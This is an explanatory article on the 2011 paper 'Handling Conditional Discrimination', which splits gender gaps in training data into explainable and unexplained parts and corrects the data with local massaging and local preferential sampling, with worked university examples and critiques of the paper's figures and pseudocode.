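# "Handling Conditional Discrimination" (2011) by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders

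## The problem the paper set out to solve

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), by Indrė Žliobaitė, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, addresses the problem of training decision-making software on records of past decisions that were partly discriminatory. In hiring, lending and university admissions, past decisions often favoured men over women, but part of the gap has a reason that the law or an expert would accept, such as a difference in working hours. They argue that a correction should remove only the part of the gap that has no such reason. They give a formula for telling the two parts apart, and two methods, local massaging and local preferential sampling, for changing the training data accordingly.

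Research on the subject was about two years old at the time, going by Žliobaitė's research page, *Ethics, transparency and accountability of AI*, which dates the start of the field to around 2009. In 2013 the same three authors extended the work in a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, and Kamiran and Žliobaitė presented it again in a book chapter, *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*. The part of the gap they had called "bad" discrimination in 2011 became "illegal" discrimination in 2013. Both words are too strong, and "unexplained difference" is a plainer name. The quantity is a difference between percentages, and a court would need much more than that to find that anyone broke the law.

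### Learning from biased decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "accept" and "reject". A developer makes one by giving a learning algorithm a table of past cases. Each row lists a person's attributes, such as age, education and postal code, and a label that records the decision, positive if the person got the loan or the job and negative if not. The algorithm looks for patterns that connect the attributes with the label, and the classifier applies those patterns to new applicants. If the people who made the past decisions held women to a higher standard, the classifier will probably do the same. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider this much more harmful than a single biased decision, because the classifier discriminates systematically.

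Gender is the sensitive attribute in this example, the characteristic that the law forbids using to make the decision. Deleting it from the table before training, the obvious remedy, often fails because other attributes carry some of the same information. In the paper's example, where postal code and race are strongly related, a classifier trained without race can still discriminate by race by treating some postal codes worse than others, which is known as the redlining effect.

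Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured how strong the effect can be. They trained decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions about their attributes, on four datasets, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it. On US census data about income, the tree gave men the positive label 16.48 percentage points more often than women when trained with gender, and 16.65 points more often when trained without it. On Dutch census data, removing the attribute cut the gap by about half, from 34.91 points to 17.92. On the other two datasets, about credit in Germany and crime in American communities, the gap shrank by only about two points.

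Going further and deleting every attribute that correlates with the sensitive one often discards useful information. A postal code, for example, also carries information about house prices, which a mortgage lender has good reason to consider, and a classifier without it will make more mistakes. Žliobaitė and colleagues want a classifier that uses the legitimate information in such an attribute without using what it reveals about race or gender.

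### Earlier methods and equal acceptance rates

In 2009 and 2010, Calders, Kamiran, Pechenizkiy and Verwer worked in various combinations on classifiers that avoid the redlining effect. They all considered a classifier free of discrimination when the total difference in its predictions was zero. The total difference is the percentage of men who receive the positive label minus the percentage of women who do. By this standard, a classifier that accepts 10 percent of male applicants must also accept 10 percent of female applicants.

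They reached that target in several ways. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, posed the general problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, modified the naive Bayes classifier; one version trains a separate model for each group and then balances the two. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy built a similar constraint into decision trees in the same year. The 2011 paper adapts two other methods, which alter the training data and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

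Massaging changes labels until men and women have the same acceptance rate. A ranker, a model that orders people by their estimated probability of acceptance, picks out the rejected women closest to acceptance and the accepted men closest to rejection, and the method flips the labels of equal numbers of both. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, four of five men and two of five women got the job, so flipping one label in each group brings both to three in five.

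Preferential sampling changes who is in the dataset without changing anyone's label. Among people near the borderline, it duplicates accepted women and rejected men and deletes rejected women and accepted men until gender and outcome are unrelated. If 8 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men were accepted, the method ends with 10 accepted and 10 rejected people of each gender.

Both are global methods, meaning they equalise acceptance rates across the whole dataset. They need to know each person's gender during training, but the finished classifier can make predictions without it. They can work very well by their own standard. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on the US income data, preferential sampling reduced one classifier's total difference from 17.93 points to 0.11. In 2011, Žliobaitė and colleagues questioned whether a total difference of zero is the right target.

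### The objection from working hours

Their example uses the same US income data, known as Adult or Census Income. The dataset describes 48,842 people from a 1994 survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult later became the standard test case in the field. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it, and traced the first such use to work by Calders and others in 2009.

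Women in the dataset work 36.4 hours a week on average, and men 42.4. Suppose a classifier sets salaries, and someone corrects it so that men and women both earn $20,000 a year on average. Because men work six more hours a week, they would earn about 14 percent less per hour than women. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, meaning the correction is so large that the previously favoured group now does worse than comparable people in the other group.

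Alongside the hours, *Handling Conditional Discrimination* gives annual income, in thousands of dollars, as 10.9 for women, 30.4 for men and 23.9 for everyone. These figures cannot be average incomes, because the dataset records only whether a person's income is over $50,000. Both the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), by Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, list income as having just two values.

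The printed figures are the percentages of women, men and all people who earn more than $50,000. Across the whole dataset, that share is 23.93 percent. Kamiran and Calders report 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points between their shares, and only 10.9 and 30.4 percent fit all these numbers. As an independent check, Ding and colleagues put a 1994 income of $50,000 at the 76th percentile of the population and the 89th percentile among women, so about 24 percent of everyone and 11 percent of women earned more. The mistake was easy to miss because $23,900 is a believable average income for a year in which the median was $26,000.

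On the Adult dataset, the classifier predicts incomes rather than setting salaries, and a global method makes it predict a high income for the same percentage of men as of women. If long hours are a fair reason for a high income, and more men work long hours, then equal percentages overall require the classifier to favour women over men who work the same hours.

Comparing people in similar positions has some legal support. Kamiran and Calders cite the US Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal jobs in the same workplace. A method based only on overall acceptance rates does not make this comparison.

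Still, hours are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Men in the Adult dataset work about 16 percent longer than women and are nearly three times as likely to earn over $50,000. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because a small difference in pay can produce a large difference in how many people earn above a high threshold. But they suggest it would be a mistake either to ignore working hours or to attribute the entire gap to them.

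### How the authors model past discrimination

Deciding which part of a gap to remove requires some account of how discrimination got into the records. Žliobaitė and colleagues base theirs on experimental findings from the social sciences, as reported in Hart's 2005 law review article on unconscious discrimination. They treat a past human decision as three steps.

1. The decision maker assesses the candidate's qualifications and arrives at a score, r = G(X). Here X stands for all the candidate's attributes except gender, and the authors assume that the assessment is objective.
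2. The decision maker then adjusts the score for gender, adding a fixed amount b for a man and subtracting the same b for a woman. The adjusted score is r* = r + b or r* = r − b.
3. The decision maker accepts the candidate if r* is above a threshold θ. Where places are limited, the decision maker instead ranks all candidates by r* and accepts the best n.

With a threshold of 70 and a b of 5, values also used in the paper's simulated data, a man needs an original score above 65 and a woman needs one above 75. If both score 72, only the man gets in. If both score 80, both get in, and if both score 60, neither does. The bias is present in all three cases, but it changes the outcome only for people whose original score lies within b of the threshold. This is why the earlier methods, massaging and preferential sampling, and their local versions all concentrate on borderline cases when correcting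 the data.

An ordinary classifier learns to imitate r*, the biased score. A fair one has to separate r* into the qualifications G(X) and the gender adjustment, and then drop the adjustment. This is difficult because some of the attributes in X, such as working hours, contribute to a person's qualifications and also correlate with gender. From the decisions alone, it is hard to tell a reward for long hours from a reward for being a man. The paper departs from earlier methods, which in effect attributed the whole relation between gender and outcome to the adjustment.

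This is a very simple model of real decisions, in which every woman loses the same b, whatever her field or age. It also assumes that the fair threshold lies exactly halfway between the thresholds for men and women. Records of who got in can show that women needed ten points more than men, but not where the fair threshold lay. A larger worry is that the objective score can itself reflect discrimination. If a woman has weaker qualifications because an employer once denied her training, the model includes them in her objective score and captures only the discrimination that came afterwards.

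### Three assumptions

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders state three conditions under which their method is valid. The first is that the law or an expert in the field, independently of the data analysis, names both the sensitive attribute and the explanatory attribute, which is an acceptable reason for different outcomes. This choice can't be calculated. The Adult dataset, for example, has an attribute called "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". It is closely tied to gender, and they doubt that it is a good explanation for a difference in income, but they find working hours reasonable. They don't treat every case as settled. Marital status is one of the explanatory attributes tested in turn in their 2011 experiments, but Kamiran and Žliobaitė's *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* gives it as an example of a factor that the law might class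 as discriminatory.

The second condition is that the explanatory attribute must be related to the sensitive attribute and provide objective information about the label. For example, working hours can explain part of an income gap between men and women only if men and women work different hours and those hours are relevant to income. The data can show both relations, but a statistical relation with the label doesn't prove that the information is objective.

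The third condition is the most restrictive. "Handling Conditional Discrimination" assumes that past decision makers discriminated directly, by looking at gender itself, rather than through a proxy. Redlining may appear when someone trains a classifier on the records, but the records themselves must be free of it. Many real cases do not meet this condition, including one in the paper's introduction. A lawsuit accused one of the world's largest consultancy firms of discriminating against ethnic minorities by rejecting job candidates with criminal records. The firm did not need to look at race, since race and criminal records were correlated. If an analyst took that firm's past decisions and chose criminal record as the explanatory attribute, the method could count the resulting gap between ethnic groups as explained and leave it in place. The only safeguard is the first condition, and it works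 only if a court or an expert rejects criminal record as an explanation.

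## Measuring how much of a gap is explainable

### Choosing the explanatory attribute

Before anyone can split a gap into two parts, the law or an expert has to specify an acceptable explanation, such as working hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest using information gain to check how strongly a candidate attribute is related to gender and to the label. Information gain measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another.

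Low information gain can rule an attribute out as an explanation, but high information gain doesn't make it a legitimate one. In the Adult income data, race is almost unrelated to gender, so it explains almost none of the income gap between men and women. Relationship status, which has values such as "husband" and "wife", explains a large part of the gap and would be one of the best candidates on statistical grounds alone. But it reveals a person's gender. It is also hard to use in practice, because the calculation needs an acceptance rate for both men and women at every value of the attribute, and the data contain hardly any women recorded as "husband".

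Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, ask who the expert should be and point out that experts can be biased or make mistakes. The calculation would not reveal such a mistake, and causal methods for testing the expert's choice came only later.

### The formulas

Let m stand for men, f for women, + for the positive label and e for a value of the explanatory attribute. P(+|m) is then the share of men with the positive label, P(e|m) is the share of men who have the value e, and P(+|e, m) is the acceptance rate among those men. The total difference is

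D_all = P(+|m) − P(+|f)

To find the explainable part, the analyst needs to know how often people with the value e would have got in if gender had made no difference. Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate this corrected rate as the plain average of the men's rate and the women's rate:

P*(+|e) = [P(+|e, m) + P(+|e, f)] / 2

The explainable difference is the gap that would remain if everyone with the same value of e had this same chance:

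D_expl = Σ [P(e|m) − P(e|f)] × P*(+|e)

The sum runs over all the values of e. It is zero if men and women have the same distribution of values, or if every value has the same corrected rate. The unexplained difference is what is left:

D_bad = D_all − D_expl

A positive D_bad means that women did worse than comparable men, and a negative one means that men did worse than comparable women.

### Two university examples

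Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate the formulas with an invented university that offers medicine and computer science. It has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Four in five women apply for medicine, and four in five men apply for computer science. The programme they apply for is the explanatory attribute. All applicants take a test, and men and women do equally well on it.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
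|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted in Example 1 | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |
| Accepted in Example 2 | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |

In Example 1, the university accepts 360 men and 240 women, or 36 percent against 24 percent, so D_all is 12 percentage points. Men and women have the same chance of acceptance within each programme, so the corrected rates equal the actual ones, 20 percent for medicine and 40 percent for computer science. Of the men, 20 percent applied to medicine, compared with 80 percent of the women, a difference of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. For computer science the difference is +0.6. D_expl is therefore −0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 12 points. D_bad is zero because the whole gap comes from women applying more often to medicine, which is harder to get into.

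In Example 2 the university favours men by ten percentage points in both programmes. One programme accepts 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women, and the other accepts 45 percent of men and 35 percent of women. Overall, the university accepts 41 percent of men and 19 percent of women, a gap of 22 points. Averaging the men's and women's rates within each programme gives corrected rates of 20 and 40 percent, the same as in Example 1, so D_expl is again 12 points and the other 10 are unexplained. A method that equalised the overall acceptance rates would remove all 22 points, including the 12 that come from the applicants' choice of programme.

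The formulas give no margin of error, which matters when groups are small. In their chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, edited by Custers, Calders and colleagues, Kamiran and Žliobaitė repeat Example 2 with a tenth as many applicants. Twenty men apply for medicine and five get in. If one more had got in, D_bad would have been 12.5 points instead of 10.

### Averaging the two rates or pooling the applicants

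Instead of averaging, one could estimate a programme's fair acceptance rate as the share of all its applicants that the university actually accepted. In Example 2 that is 170 out of 1,000 for medicine, or 17 percent, and 430 out of 1,000 for computer science, or 43 percent. (The paper misprints the second figure once, as 440 and 44 percent.) With these pooled rates, D_expl rises to 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points and D_bad falls to 6.4, so more than a third of the difference that averaging leaves unexplained now counts as explained.

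Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling because it lets the bias against women affect the standard. Most applicants for medicine are women, so their lowered acceptance rate dominates the pooled rate, and medicine looks more selective than it would have been without the bias. In computer science, the raised rate for men dominates. A classifier built to match the pooled rates would therefore accept too few applicants to medicine. It would no longer discriminate by gender directly, but it would still do so indirectly, by redlining the programme that most women apply to.

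Example 2 also supports averaging. Women are at a ten-point disadvantage in both programmes, so a measure of that disadvantage should give ten. Averaging does so whichever programmes men and women apply to, while pooling does so only if both programmes have the same mix of men and women.

The averaging rule follows from the paper's model of discrimination, which puts the fair threshold halfway between the thresholds for men and women. But the average of the two acceptance rates equals the rate at the fair threshold only if scores are evenly spread between the two thresholds. For very selective programmes, the average can be well off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the fair threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and bias lowers the threshold for men and raises it for women by half a standard deviation. The programme would accept 15.9 percent of men and 2.3 percent of women,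 which average 9.1 percent, while the fair rate is 6.7 percent.

A second difficulty is that averaging assumes unlimited places. In Example 2, the corrected rates would raise the number of medical students from 170 to 200 and reduce computer scientists from 430 to 400. A bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, but a medical school with 170 places can't take 200 students. If both programmes kept their numbers fixed and stopped favouring men, the remaining gap would be 15.6 points, the pooled answer. Žliobaitė and colleagues recognise that universities often fill a fixed number of places, and say that the right scenario depends on the application. Their formula still uses the average, which suits lending better than their example of university admissions.

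Later accounts are not quite consistent about this average. A footnote in the chapter in Custers and colleagues' book says it should be weighted by each programme's share of the applicants. The weights change nothing in the example, where the two programmes are the same size, and it is hard to see why a programme's size should determine how much the men's rate counts against the women's. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, returns to the plain average and calls the result the "unexplained difference".

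### An older formula from demography

D_bad can also be written without subtracting anything from the total:

D_bad = Σ [P(e|m) + P(e|f)] / 2 × [P(+|e, m) − P(+|e, f)]

In this form, D_bad is a weighted average of the gaps between men and women within each programme. Each programme's weight is the average of the share of men who chose it and the share of women who did. In Example 2, each programme has a weight of (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, so D_bad is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

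The two forms agree because each programme's contribution to the total difference can be split into two products. The contribution is the men's share times the men's rate, minus the women's share times the women's rate. This equals the difference in shares times the average rate, plus the average share times the difference in rates. Summing the first product over all programmes gives D_expl, and summing the second gives D_bad.

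The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from one population being older. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives Kitagawa's formulas for a single factor, which match those of Žliobaitė and colleagues term by term. Kitagawa's "Gross X" is D_expl, and her "Residual X" is D_bad. The 2011 paper does not cite Kitagawa. Its contribution was to use the split as a target for correcting training data.

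In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a more general version of Kitagawa's method. It fits a separate regression for each group, for example predicting wages from education and experience. The explained part of the wage gap comes from differences in the groups' average characteristics. The rest comes from differences in the regression coefficients, meaning how much wages change with each characteristic, and Oaxaca interpreted this unexplained part as discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give identical results if the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, the regressions are ordinary linear ones, and the analyst averages the two groups' coefficients. The regression method can also handle working hours as a number, whereas Kitagawa's needs them grouped into bands.

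Regression users also have to choose a standard, which can be the men's rates, the women's rates or an average. In Example 2 all three happen to give 12 explained points, because the two programmes' acceptance rates are 20 points apart for both men and women. But suppose medicine accepts 20 percent of everyone, and computer science accepts 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men. With the same applicants, the total gap is again 22 points, but the explained part is 18 points at the men's rates, 6 at the women's rates and 12 at the average. The data don't determine which rates to use, so the unexplained part could be 4, 16 or 10 points.

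The unexplained part is not all discrimination, either. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026), which applies the Oaxaca-Blinder method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, includes the contribution of unobserved factors in that part. At the university, a real difference in qualifications that nobody recorded would end up in D_bad. Adding explanatory attributes does not necessarily make D_bad smaller. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, an earlier version of their article, quote Kitagawa's warning that a difference between two rates is unlike the variance in a regression, which more variables increasingly "explain". If a new attribute shows that women were better qualified than men, the unexplained part grows.

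### Discrimination that the measure misses

Because D_bad is an average of gaps, gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose medicine accepts 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women, as in Example 2, but computer science accepts 35 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Each programme has a weight of one half, so D_bad is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The total and explainable differences are both 12 points, as in Example 1, where the university treated everyone equally. Yet a woman who wanted to study medicine would not benefit from women's advantage in computer science. An analyst can easily catch this by checking the gap in each programme as well as the average. The local correction methods work on one programme at a time, so they would still act on both gaps.

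The problem is harder when the university changes the acceptance rates of whole programmes. Suppose it cuts medicine to 10 percent and raises computer science to 50 percent, for both men and women. It still accepts 600 people, but now 42 percent of men and 18 percent of women get in, a gap of 24 points, twice as large as in Example 1. Men and women have equal chances within each programme, so D_bad is zero and all 24 points count as explained, even if the university made the change to keep women out.

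Kamiran and Žliobaitė describe this kind of redlining in Custers and colleagues' book. They imagine an admissions committee that cannot see applicants' gender but knows that women prefer medicine, so it can reject more women by lowering medicine's acceptance rate. They therefore require a classifier both to treat men and women equally within each programme and to keep each programme's acceptance rate consistent with the original data. If the corrected rates in the original data were 20 and 40 percent, only 12 points of the 24-point gap are explainable.

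This works for a new classifier if the old rates were sound. If the university had made the change before the records began, the original data would contain the rates of 10 and 50 percent, and the formula would not detect a problem. "Handling Conditional Discrimination" avoids this by assuming that the records are free of redlining. In the 2015 survey, Žliobaitė builds a justified standard into the definition of a fair model and calls finding one "non-trivial and very challenging".

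### An experiment with simulated applicants

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested how the two parts of a gap behave when a classifier learns from the records. They simulated 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants and gave each a whole-number test score from 1 to 100, with every score equally likely. An applicant is admitted if their score, after adjustments for programme and gender, is above 70. The programme adjustment subtracts *a* points for medicine and adds *a* points for computer science. The gender adjustment is the *b* from their model of past decisions.

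Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders tested three cases. In Case I only the programme matters (a = 10, b = 0), in Case II only gender matters (a = 0, b = 5), and in Case III both do (a = 10, b = 5). In each case they varied the share of women applying for medicine from 0 to 100 percent, and had the same share of men apply for computer science. They then trained a decision tree on the test score and the programme, without gender.

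In Case I the total difference varies with the applicants' choices, but D_bad stays at zero in both the records and the tree's predictions. In Case II the records show a ten-point gap, all of it unexplained. Removing gender from the training data solves the problem only when men and women choose each programme at the same rate. Otherwise the tree uses the programme as a substitute for gender.

In Case II, men need a score above 65 and women need one above 75. Suppose 90 percent of women choose medicine and 90 percent of men choose computer science. Nearly all applicants for medicine who scored between 66 and 75 are then women, whom the university rejected. Nearly all applicants for computer science with those scores are men, whom it accepted. A tree that predicts the majority outcome will therefore require more than 75 for medicine and more than 65 for computer science, although the programmes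 were equally selective. It will accept 34 percent of men and 26 percent of women.

Such a tree treats men and women in the same programme alike. If an analyst computed the corrected rates from the tree's predictions, the eight-point gap would look fully explained, for the same reason as at the university that cut medicine to 10 percent. The gap appears unexplained only if the analyst uses the corrected rates from the original records, which are 30 percent for both programmes.

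Case III has the same acceptance rates as Example 2. When men and women choose the programmes equally often, the total difference is 10 points, and it grows as more women choose medicine. When few women do, the total can favour women even though they are discriminated against. If only 10 percent of women but 90 percent of men apply for medicine, the university accepts 33 percent of women and 27 percent of men, so women seem to have a six-point advantage. Yet in both programmes a woman needs a test score ten points higher than a man's. Women do better overall only because most apply for the less selective programme. D_expl is −16 points and D_bad is +10.

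This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The formula gives a negative total difference only when fewer than a quarter of the women apply for medicine, not whenever fewer than half do, as the paper reports. Between a quarter and a half, the total difference still shows a disadvantage for women, but it is smaller than the ten points they actually face.

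## Removing the unexplained part from the training data

### Why the authors change the records

As the simulated applicants showed, dropping gender doesn't solve the problem when men and women apply to different programmes. A developer could drop the programme as well, so that the classifier has nothing left to use as a substitute for gender. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept this solution when both programmes are equally hard to get into. In Example 2, one programme is harder to get into than the other, so a classifier without this information will make more mistakes.

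Training separate classifiers for medicine and computer science would still require the developer to correct the labels. Otherwise, the medicine classifier would learn the pooled acceptance rate of 17 percent instead of the corrected 20 percent, which is redlining again. Each classifier would also have less data to learn from. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore correct the records first and then train a single classifier on all of them.

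### Local massaging

Local massaging changes labels until men and women in each programme have the same acceptance rate, equal to the corrected rate. It has four steps.

1. Divide the records into groups by the explanatory attribute, here one group for each programme.
2. Train a ranker in each group to estimate every applicant's probability of acceptance.
3. For men and women separately, multiply their number in the group by the distance between their actual acceptance rate and the corrected rate. This gives the number of labels to change.
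4. Change that many labels, starting with the people closest to the decision boundary. Accepted men with the lowest probabilities become rejected, and rejected women with the highest probabilities become accepted.

In Example 2, 800 women applied for medicine and 15 percent got in, five percentage points below the corrected rate. The method therefore promotes 0.05 × 800 = 40 women.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
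|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptances | +40 | −10 | +10 | −40 |
| Accepted afterwards | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The corrected records are the same as those in Example 1. The total difference is now 12 points, all of it explainable. Global massaging would change the labels of 110 women and 110 men, compared with 50 of each in the local version. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, the number of pairs to change is the original total difference times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the number of people, or 0.22 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 110.

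The simulated applicants show why local massaging starts with the people closest to the decision boundary. In Case III, medicine accepts men who score above 75 and women who score above 85, and without bias everyone would need more than 80. If the ranker orders applicants by test score, local massaging rejects the men who scored 76 to 80 and accepts the women who scored 81 to 85. Everyone then has the label they would have had without the bias. This works because the simulation follows the paper's model and takes the same number of points from every woman. If some interviewers were much more biased than others, the method would still equalise the acceptance rates, but it would accept some of the wrong women.

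The university accepts 600 people both before and after the correction only because it has equal numbers of male and female applicants and the same ten-point gap in both programmes. In the Adult data, two thirds of the people are men. If the explanatory attribute explained nothing, the corrected rate would be the midpoint between 30.4 and 10.9 percent, and the share of people labelled as high earners would fall from about 24 percent to 21. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep this share constant, since a bank may have limited money to lend, and global massaging keeps it constant by changing labels in pairs.

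Anyone who programs the method from the paper's pseudocode should also check which gender has the higher acceptance rate in each group. The pseudocode always promotes women and demotes men, whether their actual rates are above or below the corrected one. If a programme had accepted 35 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the pseudocode would move the rates to 30 and 50 percent and double the gap. This is clearly unintended, since the paper describes changing labels until the rates are equal.

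### Local preferential sampling

After massaging, the records contain decisions that nobody made, and Kamiran and Calders call the method "rather intrusive". Preferential sampling avoids this by deleting and duplicating records near the boundary instead of relabelling them. Its local version divides the records, trains the rankers and computes the numbers as local massaging does.

The printed pseudocode appears to contain a mistake. It uses half the computed number for deletions and half for duplications, which removes only half of the unexplained difference. For women in medicine, the computed number is 40. Deleting 20 rejected women and duplicating 20 accepted ones leaves 140 acceptances among 800 women, or 17.5 percent instead of 20. The rate for men in medicine falls from 25 percent to 22.5. The gap in computer science also shrinks from ten points to five, so D_bad is 5 points instead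 of zero.

Relabelling one rejected woman adds an acceptance and removes a rejection, which is the same as duplicating one accepted woman and deleting one rejected woman. The number of duplications and deletions therefore should not be halved, though halving seems natural because the method does both in each group. With 40 duplications and 40 deletions, 160 of the 800 women have the positive label, which is the intended 20 percent.

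Kamiran and Calders's global version does not halve the number of people it deletes and duplicates. In their example, where 8 of 20 women are accepted, it deletes two women and duplicates two, the full number needed to reach ten acceptances. The chapter on the local methods in Custers and colleagues' book describes the sampling in words and mentions no halving either. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders's own program also seems to have used the full number in the 2011 experiments. Halving would have left about half of the unexplained difference in the training data, yet the classifiers they trained on the Adult data showed almost none.

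### Tests on real data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods on a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult dataset and on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census. The label in the Dutch data is whether a person's occupation is high-level or low-level. They left out children, people with unknown occupations and people with some middle-level occupations. They used each attribute in turn as the explanatory attribute, twelve in the Adult data and ten in the Dutch data, whether or not it was legitimate.

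Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders used J48, a standard program for building decision trees, as the classifier. They evaluated it by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

On the Adult data, removing the gender attribute left a clear unexplained difference in the decision tree's predictions. The global methods overcorrected, especially when marital status was the explanatory attribute, and less so with age or working hours. They also overcorrected on the Dutch data when education level was the explanatory attribute.

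The definitions imply that global methods overshoot whenever D_expl is positive. A successful global method makes D_all zero, and D_bad is D_all minus D_expl, so D_bad becomes negative. The experiments could only show how large this effect is on real data. It was largest for marital status and relationship status, the attributes that are hardest to defend as explanations. For working hours, the paper's main example, the case against global methods is weaker than those results suggest.

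Both local methods brought D_bad close to zero on the Adult data, except for massaging when relationship status was the explanation. This is probably because the data contain hardly any women recorded as "husband". Suppose a group has 1,000 men, of whom 400 have the positive label, and one woman, who has the negative label. The corrected rate is then 20 percent, so massaging would relabel 200 men from positive to negative because of one woman's record.

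The local methods did less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues say this is because gender isn't strongly related to any other attribute in that dataset, while they designed the methods for strong relations that lead to redlining. This explanation is not very convincing. If the other attributes revealed little about gender, leaving gender out should easily produce a fair classifier, but Kamiran and Calders found that this removed only about half of the total difference on the same census.

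Part of the difficulty may be that a classifier trained on fair data can still make unfair predictions. Suppose that after the correction, 40 percent of both men and women in a group have the positive label. A decision tree sorts people into small subgroups and predicts the more common label in each. If the attributes single out half of the men, 80 percent of whom have the positive label, the tree will accept that whole half. If the women are in subgroups where 40 percent have the positive label, it will accept none of the women.

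Kamiran and Calders's results with global preferential sampling show the same problem on a smaller scale. Their training data had no total difference, but a J48 tree trained on the Adult data still produced a difference of 3.32 points, down from 16.48.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders write in the 2011 abstract that the local methods "remove exactly the bad discrimination", but the Dutch results don't support this claim. In the abstract of the 2013 journal version, Kamiran and colleagues claim more cautiously that the methods remove "almost exclusively" the undesirable part.

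Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needs no changes to the data. It trains separate rankers for men and women and sets each one's threshold so that it accepts the corrected percentage. With J48 the results were worse, because a decision tree gives many people the same score and so can't rank them finely. The method also requires each applicant's gender at decision time. Kamiran and Calders had already objected that using gender to make decisions independent of gender is contradictory and may be hard to defend legally.

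### Accuracy when the labels are biased

Žliobaitė and colleagues report that the local methods reduced accuracy by at most 5 percent. In Custers and colleagues' book, Kamiran and Žliobaitė add that the local methods were more accurate than the global ones.

Losing five percentage points of accuracy would be considerable on the Adult data. About 76 percent of the people in it have low incomes, so a program that predicts a low income for everyone is right that often. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, a J48 tree trained on the unaltered data was right 86 percent of the time. Losing five points would halve the tree's advantage over that program.

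But both papers measured accuracy against the original labels, which are presumed to be partly wrong. In Example 2, the correction changes 100 of the 2,000 labels. If those changes are right, a perfectly fair classifier scores only 95 percent, while one that copies every biased decision scores 100 percent. So a successful correction should reduce measured accuracy somewhat.

Kamiran and Calders worked out the size of this loss in general. Suppose a classifier reproduces the records perfectly, and someone changes its predictions to reduce the total difference while keeping the number of acceptances the same. Each point of reduction then costs at least

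2 × (share of men) × (share of women)

points of accuracy. With equal numbers of men and women that is half a point, so removing the ten unexplained points in Example 2 costs five. In the Adult data, removing the whole gap of 19.45 points would cost about 8.6. Real classifiers already make mistakes, and a good ranker can find the least certain cases to change, so in practice the loss can be smaller.

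Kamiran and Calders concede that "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. They keep accuracy as a measure because any alternative would need an assumption about which labels were wrong, and would favour methods built on the same assumption. Local massaging, for example, assumes that the wrong labels are near the boundary, so it would do well in a test based on that assumption.

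Another difficulty is that the labels in the Adult data record income, not decisions. Relabelling a woman who earned less than $50,000 does not change what she earned. The lost accuracy matters if the purpose is to predict what people earn, but agreement with past incomes is a poor measure of success if the purpose is to set fair salaries. The experiments show that the local methods can reduce D_bad with a modest loss of agreement with the records, but not whether the new predictions are closer to what people deserved.

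A better test needs two labels for each person, a biased one for training and a fair one for evaluation. The simulated university could have supplied both, but the 2011 paper uses it only to study trees trained without gender. Daphne Lenders and Calders later built a more realistic dataset of this kind from records of high-school students. The fair label is whether a student passed an exam, and the biased label is people's guess of the result, based on a description of the student. Lenders and Calders found that some methods that look good in the usual tests do worse when judged by the fair labels.

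### Several explanatory attributes

A difference often has more than one legitimate reason. Salary, for instance, may depend on both working hours and experience. The simplest solution is to combine these attributes into one, with a separate group for each combination, such as long hours and little experience. This quickly produces too many groups. Five attributes with five values each give 3,125 combinations, which leaves an average of about five people per group in the Adult sample, fewer than two of them women. If everyone ends up in a separate group, there is nobody to compare them with, and the data appear to contain no discrimination.

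Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore grouped people who were similar rather than identical. They used k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres, and tried between 5 and 16 clusters on the Adult data. They then used the cluster as the explanatory attribute. The global methods again overcorrected, while the local ones brought D_bad close to zero and kept reasonable accuracy.

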